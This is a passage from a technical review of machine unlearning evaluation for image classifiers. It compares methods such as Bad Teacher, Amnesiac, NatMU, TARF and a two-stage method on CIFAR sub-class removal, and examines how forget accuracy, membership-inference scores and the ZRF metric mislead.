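Retrained models mislabel most rockets, mushrooms and lamps but label most babies and seas correctly, even though they trained on none of these images. This is probably because babies and seas look more like their siblings. A network trained to label boys, girls, men and women as "people" will usually label a baby that way too, and a picture of the sea has a horizon and sky like many pictures of plains and mountains, but a rocket has little in common with a lawn-mower. Neither paper measured how similar the siblings look, but the same split appears in every column.

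For rocket and mushroom, the retrained ResNet18 scores slightly below the 5% expected from random guessing, probably because it rates other superclasses as more likely. The target forget accuracy is about 3% for one sub-class and 83% for another in the same model, so a developer can't work it out from the list of labels, as they can in the 100-class test.

The target also varies between experiments. For rocket on ViT, it was 9% in the first paper and 22.3% in the rerun by Foster and colleagues. The rerun had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so two ViTs retrained in the same way would typically differ by nine or ten points. An unlearned ViT that labels 15% or 30% of rockets correctly could therefore match a retrained one. For sea, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points, so a method's result is much easier to judge.

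Training differences probably explain some of the variation between papers. Chundawat et al. started from networks pretrained on other images and trained them for five more passes, so their reference model may have learned something about rockets before training on CIFAR-20. He et al. trained ResNet18 for 100 passes, and their reference model correctly labelled 1.6% of test rockets and 83.6% of test seas, close to the earlier ResNet18 figures.

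The high targets also mean that a developer can do nothing and still appear to succeed. In the rerun, the original ViT labelled 96.4% of babies correctly and the retrained one 93.2%, so leaving the original unchanged would miss the target by only 3.2 points. The model can correctly label a baby "people" without being able to tell it from an adult, so forget accuracy is a very poor measure of what the model has learned about babies. Rockets are a better test in this respect, because retraining without them changes the model's answer for most rocket images.

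### Overshooting on "sea"

Foster and colleagues repeated the test on rocket and sea with more methods. The table gives forget accuracy in percent.

| Model | ResNet18 rocket | ResNet18 sea | ViT rocket | ViT sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 99.2 |
| Retrained reference | 10.7 | 91.5 | 22.3 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 82.7 | 6.2 | 89.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 6.4 | 75.1 | 3.3 | 26.0 |
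| Amnesiac | 0.8 | 46.8 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 2.2 | 75.4 | 5.1 | 97.1 |
| UNSIR | 59.2 | 95.5 | 74.9 | 94.3 |

Amnesiac scores lowest on sea for both networks, but it is the worst method when measured against the reference, 45 points too low on ResNet18 and 74 on ViT. Bad Teacher is 16 points too low on ResNet18 and 69 on ViT. These Bad Teacher results come from a group other than the method's inventors, and the gaps are much larger than in the original paper. There, Chundawat and colleagues reported 84% on sea with ResNet18, one point from their reference, and 79% with ViT, six points below it.

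UNSIR comes within four points of the reference on sea with both networks. But it also leaves most rockets correctly labelled, so it probably removed little in either case, which happens to be the right result for sea. The dampening method's 97.1% on ViT is ambiguous in the same way, since the untouched model scored 99.2%. A method's score on either rocket or sea means little unless it does well on both.

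Just in Time, which smooths the model's output around each forget image, overshot the most in the rerun. On ViT, Foster, Fogarty and colleagues found a forget accuracy of zero for all five sub-classes, including baby and sea, where the reference scored 93% and 95%. Accuracy on the retained classes also fell by about eight points in those two cases. They acknowledged that the method over-forgets on ViT, but argued that this is usually easier to correct than forgetting too little, since a developer can choose gentler settings. That advice is reasonable if the developer knows the target accuracy, but finding it requires a retrained model.

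### The Streisand effect

In the rerun by Foster and colleagues, the retrained ViT labelled 95% of seas correctly, about the same as its accuracy on the retained classes. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, accuracy was 26% on seas and 94% on the retained classes. An outsider who tried the unlearned model on a few dozen landscape photographs would see that it did badly only on seas, and could guess, without the retrained model for comparison, that the developer had removed them.

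Chundawat and colleagues warned about this Streisand effect and used it as an argument against Amnesiac. They made a model forget 50 samples from a dataset of epileptic seizure recordings. The original model had labelled 98% of those samples correctly, the reference 70%, Bad Teacher 74% and Amnesiac 30%. But in their results on the 20-class images, Amnesiac and Bad Teacher scored about the same. Amnesiac scored 4% on rocket and 78% on baby, Bad Teacher 2% and 77%, and the reference 3% and 82%.

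An unusual confidence level can reveal a removal, just as an unusual label can. Suppose a model labels a sea photograph correctly but spreads its probability almost evenly over the 20 labels, while it is sure about every other landscape. Forget accuracy would look fine, but anyone who can see the probabilities would notice. Bad Teacher tends to produce this pattern because it trains the model towards even probabilities on the removed images.

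The evidence for the effect is still mostly indirect. Foster and colleagues wrote only that Amnesiac and Bad Teacher "may be falling victim" to it, inferring this from the distance to the reference. They did not run an attack that searches for suspiciously bad answers. The harm also depends on the request, since learning that a company removed one person's photographs reveals that the person was in the training data, while the removal of all sea images reveals little about anyone.

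Recent papers still disagree about whether unlearning should aim to match the retrained model. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) describes traditional unlearning as changing the weights so that the model misclassifies the sub-class at the superclass level. By that standard, a model that mislabels every sea image has unlearned sea completely. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) also counts 0% training accuracy on aquarium fish as complete unlearning. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for comparing methods, scores accuracy, loss and output probabilities by their distance from the retrained model's, so it would heavily penalise 0% accuracy on sea.

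### Attack scores for images the model never saw

In the rerun by Foster and colleagues, the membership inference attack classified 52% of the sea images as training data for the retrained ResNet18, which had never trained on any of them. For the retrained ViT, the figure was 66%.

The attack relies on the model's confidence, which He and colleagues measure by the entropy of its output, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one label, and the attack in effect counts every image whose entropy is below some cut-off as a member. An unseen picture of the sea that looks much like the retained landscapes gets a confident answer and falls below the cut-off, while an unseen rocket usually doesn't.

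The VGG11 results from Foster, Fogarty and colleagues show the pattern clearly. All figures are percentages.

| Sub-class | Accuracy, retrained | Judged members, retrained | Judged members, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8.8 | 12.1 | 73.4 |
| Rocket | 11.5 | 14.1 | 83.0 |
| Lamp | 18.0 | 17.9 | 72.0 |
| Baby | 67.7 | 55.4 | 74.8 |
| Sea | 85.5 | 66.8 | 90.6 |

None of these images were in the retrained models' training data, yet the share classified as members rises in the same order as accuracy. The attack therefore partly measures how typical an image is of its superclass. It also picks up some information about membership, because the share is higher when the model was trained on the images. The increase is 69 points for rocket but only 19 for baby, so most of the original model's score for baby would remain even if it had not been trained on any baby images.

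Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same network and sub-class. For a ResNet18 retrained without rockets, the membership attack classified 3.9% of rockets as training data in the rerun by Foster and colleagues, 21.7% in the experiments by He and colleagues, and 52% in those by Chundawat and colleagues. An attack score of 20% after unlearning would be much too high compared with the first figure, about right compared with the second, and too low compared with the third.

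Bad Teacher nearly always scores close to zero in the two later papers. He et al. explain that the random teacher trains the model to give nearly even probabilities on forget images, so their entropy is high and the attack never classifies them as members. The reference scores 52% in one experiment on sea and 57% in another, so a score of zero there is another sign of overshooting.

Methods that use random labels can produce a more misleading result. Entropy starts low because the model is confident in the old label. It rises as the model moves away from that label, then falls as the model becomes confident in the new, wrong one. The attack score can therefore return to the reference's level even when the model labels far fewer of the removed images correctly than the reference does. This happened when He and colleagues removed a random 10% of TinyImageNet, a 200-class image set, and ran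 Amnesiac for 20 passes. The attack classified 44.1% of the removed images as members, close to the reference's 46.8%, but the model labelled none of the removed images correctly, compared with 66% for the reference.

A model that no longer works can also get a high attack score. After Fisher forgetting, the ResNet18 tested by Foster and colleagues labelled only 5.2% of the retained test images correctly, about what guessing would give, and the attack classified 43% of rockets as members. Foster and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet settled what a good attack score is, and that it was therefore unclear which method is best.

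### The zero retrain forgetting score

Chundawat and colleagues proposed the zero retrain forgetting score, or ZRF, as a measure that needs no retrained model. It compares the unlearned model $M$ with the untrained network $T_d$ on each of the $n_f$ forget images:

$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f} \mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i), T_d(x_i)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(M, T_d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(T_d \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + T_d)$$

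JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with their average $m$. With base-2 logarithms, both the divergence and the score lie between 0 and 1. The score is close to 1 when the model's outputs on forget images look as random as those of the untrained network.

Suppose the untrained network gives each of the 20 labels 5%. A model that is completely sure of one label scores about 0.15. The student from the earlier example, which gives "people" 30% and each other label 3.7%, scores about 0.91, although it still labels the baby correctly. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a model that confidently calls a baby "people" gets the same score as one that confidently calls it "fish".

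Chundawat and colleagues state that the ideal score is that of a model trained without the forget set, and that both extremes, including a score near 1, are undesirable. Their ResNet18 results show how far Bad Teacher overshoots that ideal.

| Sub-class | Original | Retrained reference | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mushroom | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lamp | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
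| Baby | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Sea | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Retraining raised the score for rocket by 0.06, and Bad Teacher raised it by 0.12. For baby and sea, the rises were 0.03 and 0.14. On sea, Bad Teacher's accuracy was only one point from the reference's, so the model gave about the right number of correct labels but with the wrong confidence. The overshoot is not surprising, because the score measures similarity to an untrained network and Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate one. The paper nevertheless describes the rise to 0.99 on rocket as a sign of effective forgetting.

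The published values also don't fit the printed formulas very well. An original model that labels 82% of rockets correctly should be fairly sure of most of them and score well below 0.87. On rockets, the paper reports an average straight-line distance of 0.67 between the probabilities from Bad Teacher and the reference, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04. With natural logarithms, the average divergence can't be less than 0.11, a quarter of the squared average distance. The code probably scaled the divergences differently. The order of the scores may still be right, but a divergence of 0.04 is weak support for the paper's claim that the two models' outputs are very close.

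Later papers have interpreted the score more simply. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024) treats values close to 1 as a sign of effective forgetting, although it says that attack scores should match those of a retrained model. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) adapts the score to speech synthesisers that can copy a voice from a short recording. In that paper, a value near 1 means that the system produces voices almost as random when given a removed speaker's recording as when given no recording. This is a sensible goal for a system that must stop imitating someone, but it would be wrong for a classifier that should still label a baby as a person.

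Without a retrained model, a developer has to estimate the ideal score some other way. Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the score on a test set, since the model has never trained on those images. This makes sense for random removal, where the removed images are of the same kinds as the test images, but it doesn't work for rockets. The original model learned to recognize rockets from the training set and makes confident predictions on new ones too, so its score on test rockets would be far from that of a model trained without rockets.

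*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) offers another score that needs no retrained model, and reports that it has a correlation of 0.92 with the divergence from a retrained model. Its unlearning method aims to match accuracy on the forgotten images to the original model's accuracy on similar images it never trained on. For the first ResNet18, the target would be 82% on rocket, where the reference scores 3%, and 97% on sea, where the reference scores 83%. The paper states that its reasoning holds only when the retain set still has images of the same class, and it treats whole-class removal separately. When a sub-class is removed, its class label remains in the retain set, but the other images with that label may be too different for the reasoning to hold.

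### Training for longer

He and colleagues tested how much these results depend on stopping at the right time. They tuned each method so that its forget accuracy came close to the reference's, which took five passes for most methods. They then ran the same settings for 20 passes. The table shows the percentage of sea images that each model labelled correctly. NatMU is their own method.

| Model | Removed images, 5 passes | Removed images, 20 passes | Test images, 5 passes | Test images, 20 passes |
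|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 80.9 | 14.0 | 75.4 | 54.2 |
| Amnesiac | 80.9 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 23.6 |
| SalUn | 82.1 | 13.8 | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| NatMU | 81.4 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 |

The reference labelled 80.1% of the removed images and 83.6% of the test images correctly. After five passes, every method closely matched it on the removed images, but the tuning ensured that. After 20 passes, three of the four were far below it. Accuracy on the retained classes stayed at 84% or higher throughout, so a developer monitoring only that figure would not have known to stop.

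The reference model never trained on seas, so the removed and test images are equally new to it, and its results on the two are almost alike. After 20 passes of Bad Teacher, the model labels 54% of the test seas correctly but only 14% of the removed ones. Much of the forgetting is therefore specific to the removed photographs and doesn't generalize to other pictures of the sea. This also creates a privacy problem, because a wrong answer on a sea photograph is now evidence that it was in the forget set.

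NatMU avoids this by never pairing a complete forget image with a wrong label. It blends each forget image separately with four retained images, one from each of the four wrong classes to which the original model gives the highest probability, and labels each blend with the retained image's class. The blending masks fade gradually across the picture, so each blend contains only part of the forget image. The model can predict the label from the retained part, and it learns to ignore the rest. Leaving out the retained part but keeping the label made forget accuracy on CIFAR-100 drop much further.

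NatMU's advantage on rocket is less clear. It labelled 6.4% of the removed rockets correctly, while the reference labelled 3.0% and Amnesiac 2.6%, so Amnesiac was closer to the reference. NatMU had the better average across the four scores mainly because of the attack, which classified 16.8% of its rockets as members, compared with 21.7% for the reference and none for Amnesiac. Given how that attack behaves, the average is a weak reason to prefer one method over the other.

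Plain fine-tuning works well for whole classes but failed on rocket in these experiments. It left 23.9% of the removed rockets correctly labelled, because the other sub-classes keep the "vehicles 2" label in use and continued training is less likely to change the answer. In another test, He and colleagues removed a sub-class they call "Vehicle2", which is not the name of any CIFAR-100 class. The reference model labelled 46% of that sub-class's test images correctly, so targets can also fall in the middle of the range. The dampening method averaged 32% accuracy on the removed images, with a standard deviation of 34 points between runs.

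A developer without a retrained model might choose settings on one sub-class and reuse them on another. When unlearning sea with the settings tuned for rocket, all four methods scored below the reference's 83.6% on test images. Bad Teacher came closest with 77.0%, followed by NatMU with 73.0%, Amnesiac with 64.6% and SalUn with 62.8%. NatMU copes best with extra training, but it still scores 10.6 points below the reference on sea when tuned only on rocket.

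## Four different requests made with the same "boy" and "girl" images

In the tests so far, the developer receives every image that the model should forget. Real requests can be vaguer. Someone who reports photographs of boys and girls may want the model to forget only those two classes, or people in general. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies this ambiguity by making four different requests with the same boy and girl images from CIFAR-100. They presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

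An unlearning request can be described by the label level of the supplied images, the model's outputs and the concept to remove. Each can be at the level of the 100 classes or the 20 superclasses. The supplied images must all belong to the concept, so a request to remove only boys can't supply images of all people. When the supplied images are of boys and girls, this leaves four possible requests.

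| Model's labels | Concept to remove | Name in the paper | Classes missing from the reference's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | Boy and girl | All matched | Boy, girl |
| 100 classes | People | Target mismatch | Baby, boy, girl, man, woman |
| 20 classes | Boy and girl | Model mismatch | Boy, girl |
| 20 classes | People | Data mismatch | Baby, boy, girl, man, woman |

Removing boy and girl from the 100-class model is ordinary class-wise unlearning, and removing them from the 20-class model is sub-class unlearning with two sub-classes instead of one. In the "people" requests, which are new, the unlearning method receives only the boy and girl images as examples to forget, while the images of babies, men and women stay among the data it may train on. Zhu and colleagues call these images "false retaining data" in their conference slides. The retrained reference model never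 trains on them because they belong to the concept to be forgotten.

### Accuracy on the target

Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on each set of labels and measured the percentage of target-concept images that the models labelled correctly after unlearning. The figures are averages over repeated runs, except for the reference, which has a single value.

| Request | Retrained reference | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
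|---|---|---|---|
| Boy and girl, 100 classes | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| People, 100 classes | 0.0 | 58.6 | 22.1 |
| Boy and girl, 20 classes | 88.2 | 95.5 | 8.1 |
| People, 20 classes | 0.0 | 90.8 | 7.0 |

Both methods nearly match the reference on the ordinary class-wise request, but each fails to match it on at least one of the others. As before, the reference scores zero where no example of the correct label remains and high where the siblings look similar, as with baby and sea.

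These scores seem to come from training images. The reference's 88.2% is 794 out of 900, which fits two classes with 450 images each. The code for the 2026 version likewise selects 4,500 of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class. So the table doesn't directly show what the models do with new photographs of boys and girls.

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent make no use of the name of the concept. They work from the same images whether the request is for "boy and girl" or for "people", so they should produce the same models in both cases, and only the scoring changes. This makes it possible to work out what happened to the babies, men and women. On the 100-class model, fine-tuning left 0.67% of boys and girls and 58.58% of all people correctly labelled. Boys and girls are two of the five classes, so the average accuracy on the other three is

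$$\frac{5 \times 58.58 - 2 \times 0.67}{3} = 97.2\%$$

The published retain accuracies give the same result to within a point, which supports the assumption that the models were the same. The next table shows this calculation for both methods.

| Model and method | Boy and girl | Baby, man and woman | The other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, fine-tuning | 0.7 | 97 | 96.4 |
| 100 classes, gradient ascent | 1.6 | 36 | 96.9 |
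| 20 classes, fine-tuning | 95.5 | 88 | 96.2 |
| 20 classes, gradient ascent | 8.1 | 6 | 97.8 |

In the 100-class model, fine-tuning scores 58.6% on "people". This is almost the same as the 60% a method would score if it completely forgot boys and girls, two of the five "people" classes, and had no effect on the other three.

Gradient ascent affected much more than the classes in the supplied images. In the 100-class model, it cut accuracy on babies, men and women to about 36%, although it used no pictures of them. This is incomplete forgetting if the request is to forget people, but serious damage if the request is to forget only boys and girls. That damage barely changes the usual scores. Retain accuracy on the boys-and-girls request was 95.0%, less than three points below the reference, because babies, men and women are only three of the 98 retained classes.

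The contrast is starker in the 20-class model, which gradient ascent left unable to label most people of any kind. Its 7.0% accuracy is seven points from the target when the request is to remove people, but its 8.1% misses the target by 80 points when the request is to remove boys and girls. In the second case, the model also fails to label most of the babies, men and women it should still recognize.

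Results from fine-tuning on the 20-class model varied a lot between runs. One run labelled 92.7% of boys and girls correctly and another 98.2%, so the gap from the reference ranged from four to ten points. The 88% for baby, man and woman is even less certain, since the standard deviation for the "people" request as a whole was eight points.

In the 20-class model, random labelling came closest to the reference's accuracy on boys and girls, averaging 87.1%. But the membership inference attack classified 98% of those images as non-members, compared with 26% for the reference. The confidence of the model unlearned with random labelling was therefore far from the reference's, as with Bad Teacher on sea.

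### Narrow examples and shared features

In the "people" requests, the "boy" and "girl" images don't cover the whole concept, which Zhu and colleagues call insufficient representation. Fine-tuning works against these requests because it continues to train the model on babies, men and women with their correct labels. In the 20-class model, each of those images raises the logit for "people", the output the request is meant to remove.

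The opposite problem arises when the 20-class model should forget boys and girls but keep other people. The supplied images cover the concept, but the model represents them in much the same way as the images it should keep, so changing how it handles one group also changes how it handles the other. Zhu and colleagues call this a lack of decomposition. In plots of the models' internal features, the five kinds of people overlap heavily in the 20-class model and are further apart in the 100-class model. This is probably because the 100-class model has to separate boys from men to label them correctly, while the 20-class model gives both the same label.

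Other researchers have found the same weakness in gradient ascent. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's frequent failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. It argues that even simple correlations prevent a developer from changing the model's behaviour on one set without affecting the other. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* starts from the same concern about retained images that share features with the removed ones.

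Shared features may not fully explain the difference between 36% and 6%. In the 20-class model, boys, babies, men and women share an output as well as features. Gradient ascent on a picture of a boy lowers the "people" logit, which the model also uses to classify babies correctly. In the 100-class model, babies have their own logit. Some of the extra damage in the 20-class model could therefore come from the last layer, even if the features were equally entangled in both models. Running gradient ascent with the last layer frozen would help separate the two causes.

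How far forgetting spreads also depends on the classes. Zhu and colleagues ran the same four requests on CIFAR-10 with automobile images, where the wider concept was "vehicle", made up of automobiles and trucks. By the same arithmetic, gradient ascent on the automobiles left accuracy on trucks at 83% in the ten-class model, but at only 13% in a model trained on five merged classes. Accuracy on trucks in the ten-class model thus fell much less than accuracy on babies, men and women did in the 100-class model, although the networks and the method were the same.

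### Representation gravity

Zhu and colleagues use the term representation gravity for this tendency of nearby images to move together during unlearning. Let $h(x)$ be the features that the network computes for image $x$ just before its last layer, and let $h^*$ be the average of those features over the supplied images. The closer $h(x)$ is to $h^*$, the more the model's loss on $x$ should change when gradient ascent raises its loss on the supplied images. They measure the effect by the size of that change:

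$$I_{\text{con}}(x, y) = \big|\,\ell(f_{\theta}(x), y) - \ell(f_{\theta^t}(x), y)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $y$ is the image's label, $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta^t$ is the weights after a short period $t$ of gradient ascent. Suppose the loss rises from 0.1 to 2.1 on a picture of a baby and from 0.1 to 0.15 on a picture of a truck. The baby picture has a gravity of 2.0 and the truck picture 0.05, so the baby picture is much more likely to belong with the supplied images of boys and girls.

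The 2024 version supported the idea mainly with measurements of distance, loss and accuracy. The revised version adds a theorem, according to the website Papernotes, which summarises machine-learning papers. After one step of gradient ascent on a group of images $s_1$, the difference between its loss and that of another group $s_2$ satisfies

$$\Delta L_{s_1,s_2}(\theta_{t+1}) \le L_{s_1}(\theta_t) - L_{s_2}(\theta_t) + \eta\, \lambda\, C\, \mathbb{E}[d_h(x_1, x_2)]\, \|\nabla L_{s_1}(\theta_t)\| + O(\eta^2)$$

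The step size is $\eta$, and $d_h(x_1, x_2)$ is the distance between the features of two images, one from each group. The factor $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the features respond to a change in the weights, and $C$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The last term is negligible for small steps. If the two groups start with similar losses and have similar features, the right-hand side is small, so one step of gradient ascent on $s_1$ can't raise the loss on $s_1$ far above the loss on $s_2$.

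The theorem gives only an upper limit. Groups with similar features have to move together, but the theorem doesn't prove that groups with different features move apart. Two distant groups could both lose accuracy, for instance if gradient ascent damaged the whole network. Using gravity to decide which images do not belong to a concept therefore depends on experiments rather than on the theorem.

### How TARF works

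The researchers' own method, target-aware forgetting or TARF, uses gravity to look for the missing part of the concept. It combines gradient ascent on the supplied images $D_f$ with ordinary training on a selected part of all the remaining images, $D_{un}$:

$$L = -\frac{k(t)}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell(f(x),y) \;+\; \frac{1}{|D_{un}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{un}} \tau(x,y,t)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

The weight $k(t)$ sets the strength of the gradient ascent, and $\tau$ is 1 for images the method trains on and 0 for images it leaves out. The run has three phases.

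1. In target identification, $\tau$ is 0 for every remaining image, so the method does gradient ascent on the supplied images alone. It then ranks the other classes by how much accuracy each has lost. It treats the classes with the largest losses as hidden parts of the concept.
2. In target separation, gradient ascent continues while the method also trains on the images that it has decided to keep. The two together are meant to pull apart features that boys and girls share with, for example, men and women.
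3. In retraining approximation, gradient ascent has ended and the method only trains on the images it keeps. This repairs damage and moves the model towards the retrained reference.

The strength of the gradient ascent falls steadily to zero, following $k(t) = k(T - t - t_0)/T$. On CIFAR-100, the method makes $T = 10$ passes with $t_0 = 2$, so with $k = 0.05$ the strength is 0.035 after one pass and zero after eight. Zhu and colleagues found that a constant or growing strength matched the reference less well, which makes sense when the aim is to reach a particular accuracy rather than to maximize the error.

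TARF leaves out the images of the hidden classes it finds. Zhu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on those images, which produced about as much forgetting of the target but reduced retain accuracy more. In the 100-class model, babies, men and women then lose their labels in the same way as in ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Once TARF has found the missing classes, the "people" request becomes an ordinary class-wise one, so TARF's success on it has the same limits as any other class-wise result.

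### Results across the four requests

TARF did well on all four requests in the 2024 version. In the 100-class model, it left no images of boys or girls correctly labelled when the request was to forget those two classes, and 0.3% of images of people when the request was to forget people. In the 20-class model, it left no images of people correctly labelled when the request was to forget people. When the request was to forget only boys and girls in the 20-class model, TARF scored 84.8% on those images, against 88.2% for the reference, and the attack classified 28.9% of them as non-members, against 25.8% for the reference.

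The paper sums up each result as a gap, the average distance from the reference across four scores: target accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and the attack score. Papernotes gives the CIFAR-100 gaps from the 2026 version, in percentage points.

| Request | Gradient ascent | SalUn | SCRUB | TARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy and girl, 100 classes | 3.01 | 9.10 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| People, 100 classes | 8.86 | 27.35 | 29.90 | 0.21 |
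| Boy and girl, 20 classes | 39.68 | 25.15 | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| People, 20 classes | 2.43 | 36.89 | 45.54 | 1.17 |

SCRUB is the best of these methods on the ordinary class-wise request and the worst on both "people" requests. In the 2024 results for the 100-class model, it labelled no boys or girls correctly but still labelled 59.6% of all people correctly, or about 99% of the babies, men and women, so it removed exactly what the developer supplied. A near-perfect score on a matched request is therefore weak evidence that a method will remove a whole concept when the request names only part of it, and a precise method can leave more of the concept behind than a less precise one.

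That is not a fault in SCRUB if the person wanted only boys and girls removed. On the 20-class model, gradient ascent damages everything similar as well, which is very bad for that request but nearly ideal for one meant to cover similar images too. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on what the request means.

SCRUB's gap on the boy and girl request also changed between versions, from 78 points in 2024 to 2.45 in the revision, probably because the researchers changed its settings. In the 2024 version, SCRUB left the 20-class model with retain accuracy below 15%. The gaps for gradient ascent are the same as in the 2024 paper's main table.

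The basic pattern doesn't depend on the network. When Zhu and colleagues removed boys and girls from 20-class versions of VGG-19 and a wide ResNet, the references labelled 87% and 88% of them correctly. Fine-tuning scored 95% and 97%, gradient ascent 0% and 4%, and TARF 83% and 88%. TARF matched the reference almost exactly on the wide ResNet but forgot slightly too much on VGG-19. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a smaller network has more trouble separating features that are already entangled.

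Another test supplied images from only one class, with "people" as the target. The 100-class model still labelled 74% of the target correctly after fine-tuning and 49% after gradient ascent, but none after TARF. A second test widened the target to seven classes with similar features and supplied two of them. The model again labelled none of the target correctly after TARF, compared with 68% after fine-tuning. This second test favours TARF, because TARF searches by similarity and the target was defined by similarity.

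### Knowing how many classes to remove

For the "people" request on the 100-class model, Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer knows how many of the remaining classes belong to the concept. TARF needs this number to set the cutoff in its ranking. If the number is three, TARF drops the three classes that lost the most accuracy. If the number is too low, part of the concept stays in the training data, and if it is too high, the model loses classes that were not part of the request.

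In CIFAR-100, a developer who knows that "people" has three more classes has presumably seen the list of superclasses, which also gives the names of those classes. The developer could then add all the baby, man and woman images to the forget set and use any class-wise method. This is even easier with the 20-class model, because the missing images are already labeled "people" in the training data. The assumption that the developer knows how much is missing is more reasonable for a large collection without useful labels, where a developer might be able to estimate how much of the data shows people without knowing which images do. Requests for text can be incomplete in the same way, when a few documents represent a whole subject.

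TARF's settings also depend on what the request means. For boys and girls in the 20-class CIFAR-100 model, the starting strength $k$ was 0.5, ten times the value for the other three requests. A developer couldn't tell which value to use from the supplied images, because they were the same for all four requests. The images don't identify the intended concept either. Pictures of boys and girls could equally stand for "children", which would add babies but not men or women, and gravity alone can't determine which concept the person had in mind.

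Even with the right number of classes, the search can pick the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues supplied two classes from each CIFAR-100 superclass in turn and checked which ten classes lost the most accuracy under gradient ascent. The other members were hard to find this way for some superclasses, such as "fish" and "aquatic mammals", whose members don't form a group distinct from other animals. They advise against using such superclasses for this kind of request, but a person who wants a model to forget fish won't first check whether fish form a distinct cluster in its features. Superclasses whose members look little alike are likely to be difficult as well. For example, gradient ascent on rockets probably wouldn't identify lawn-mowers as part of the same superclass.

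## Removing "aquarium fish" and checking the other fish

Gradient ascent on boys and girls made the model worse at labelling babies, men and women, but average retain accuracy barely changed. Simple arithmetic shows how much damage can occur with so little effect on the average.

Take a 20-class model that should forget one sub-class. Of the 10,000 test images, 100 show the removed sub-class and 9,900 belong to the retained ones. The four sibling classes supply only 400 of those 9,900. If accuracy on the siblings falls by 25 points, the model mislabels 100 more images, and average retain accuracy falls by

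$$\frac{400 \times 25}{9{,}900} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

If the model started at 80% accuracy on the sibling classes and then mislabelled every image in them, average accuracy would fall by only 3.2 points. A slight loss spread over all the classes could cause the same drop.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, by Jingpu Cheng and colleagues, therefore splits the retain set into an adjacent retain set, which contains the examples most closely related to the forget set, and a remote retain set, which contains the rest. In a 20-class CIFAR model, the adjacent set contains the four sibling classes and the remote set contains the other 95.

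### What happened to the other fish

Cheng and colleagues removed aquarium fish from a 20-class ResNet18, leaving its sibling subclasses flatfish, ray, shark and trout. They picked the forget class alphabetically, so there is no reason to think it suits their method.

The table gives accuracy in percent, on training images for the aquarium fish and on test images for everything else. The last column is the weighted average of the two columns before it. DELETE is the method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, which trains a model to copy the original model's outputs, but with the removed class's output set to zero. The two-stage method is from Cheng and colleagues.

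| Model | Aquarium fish | Other four fish | Other 95 classes | All retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Retrained reference | 38.4 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 77.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 37.4 | 39.3 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 2.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| Two-stage method | 0.0 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

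DELETE and the two-stage method both reduce accuracy on aquarium fish to zero, and their average accuracies over all retained classes differ by only two points. But the model labels 3% of the other fish correctly after DELETE and 78% after the two-stage method. DELETE also has a higher average than Munba, a method that treats forgetting and retention as two players in a bargaining game. After Munba, the model averaged 75.1% but still labelled 70% of the other fish correctly. DELETE probably fails here because it was designed to remove whole classes. In a 20-class model, it suppresses the output "fish", which is also the correct label for the other fish.

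Selective Synaptic Dampening's accuracy is within a point of the reference on aquarium fish but 45 points below it on the other fish, which forget accuracy alone doesn't show. Cheng and colleagues ran it with $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the values that Foster and colleagues had tuned on rocket and "vehicles 2". A higher threshold might have helped, as it did for "baby".

The damage also depends on the network. After unlearning with SCRUB, accuracy on the other fish was 54.8% for ResNet18 but 89.6% for a ViT, compared with 89.5% for the two-stage method on the ViT. Both methods left the ViT correctly labelling at most 3% of new aquarium fish images, so the two-stage method's large advantage on ResNet18 nearly disappears.

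### How the two-stage method works

The first stage raises the loss on the forget set, $L_f$, while holding the loss on the remote retain set, $L_{\text{rem}}$, at its original value $L_{\text{rem}}^0$. It minimises

$$-L_f + \lambda\,(L_{\text{rem}} - L_{\text{rem}}^0) + \frac{\mu}{2}(L_{\text{rem}} - L_{\text{rem}}^0)^2$$

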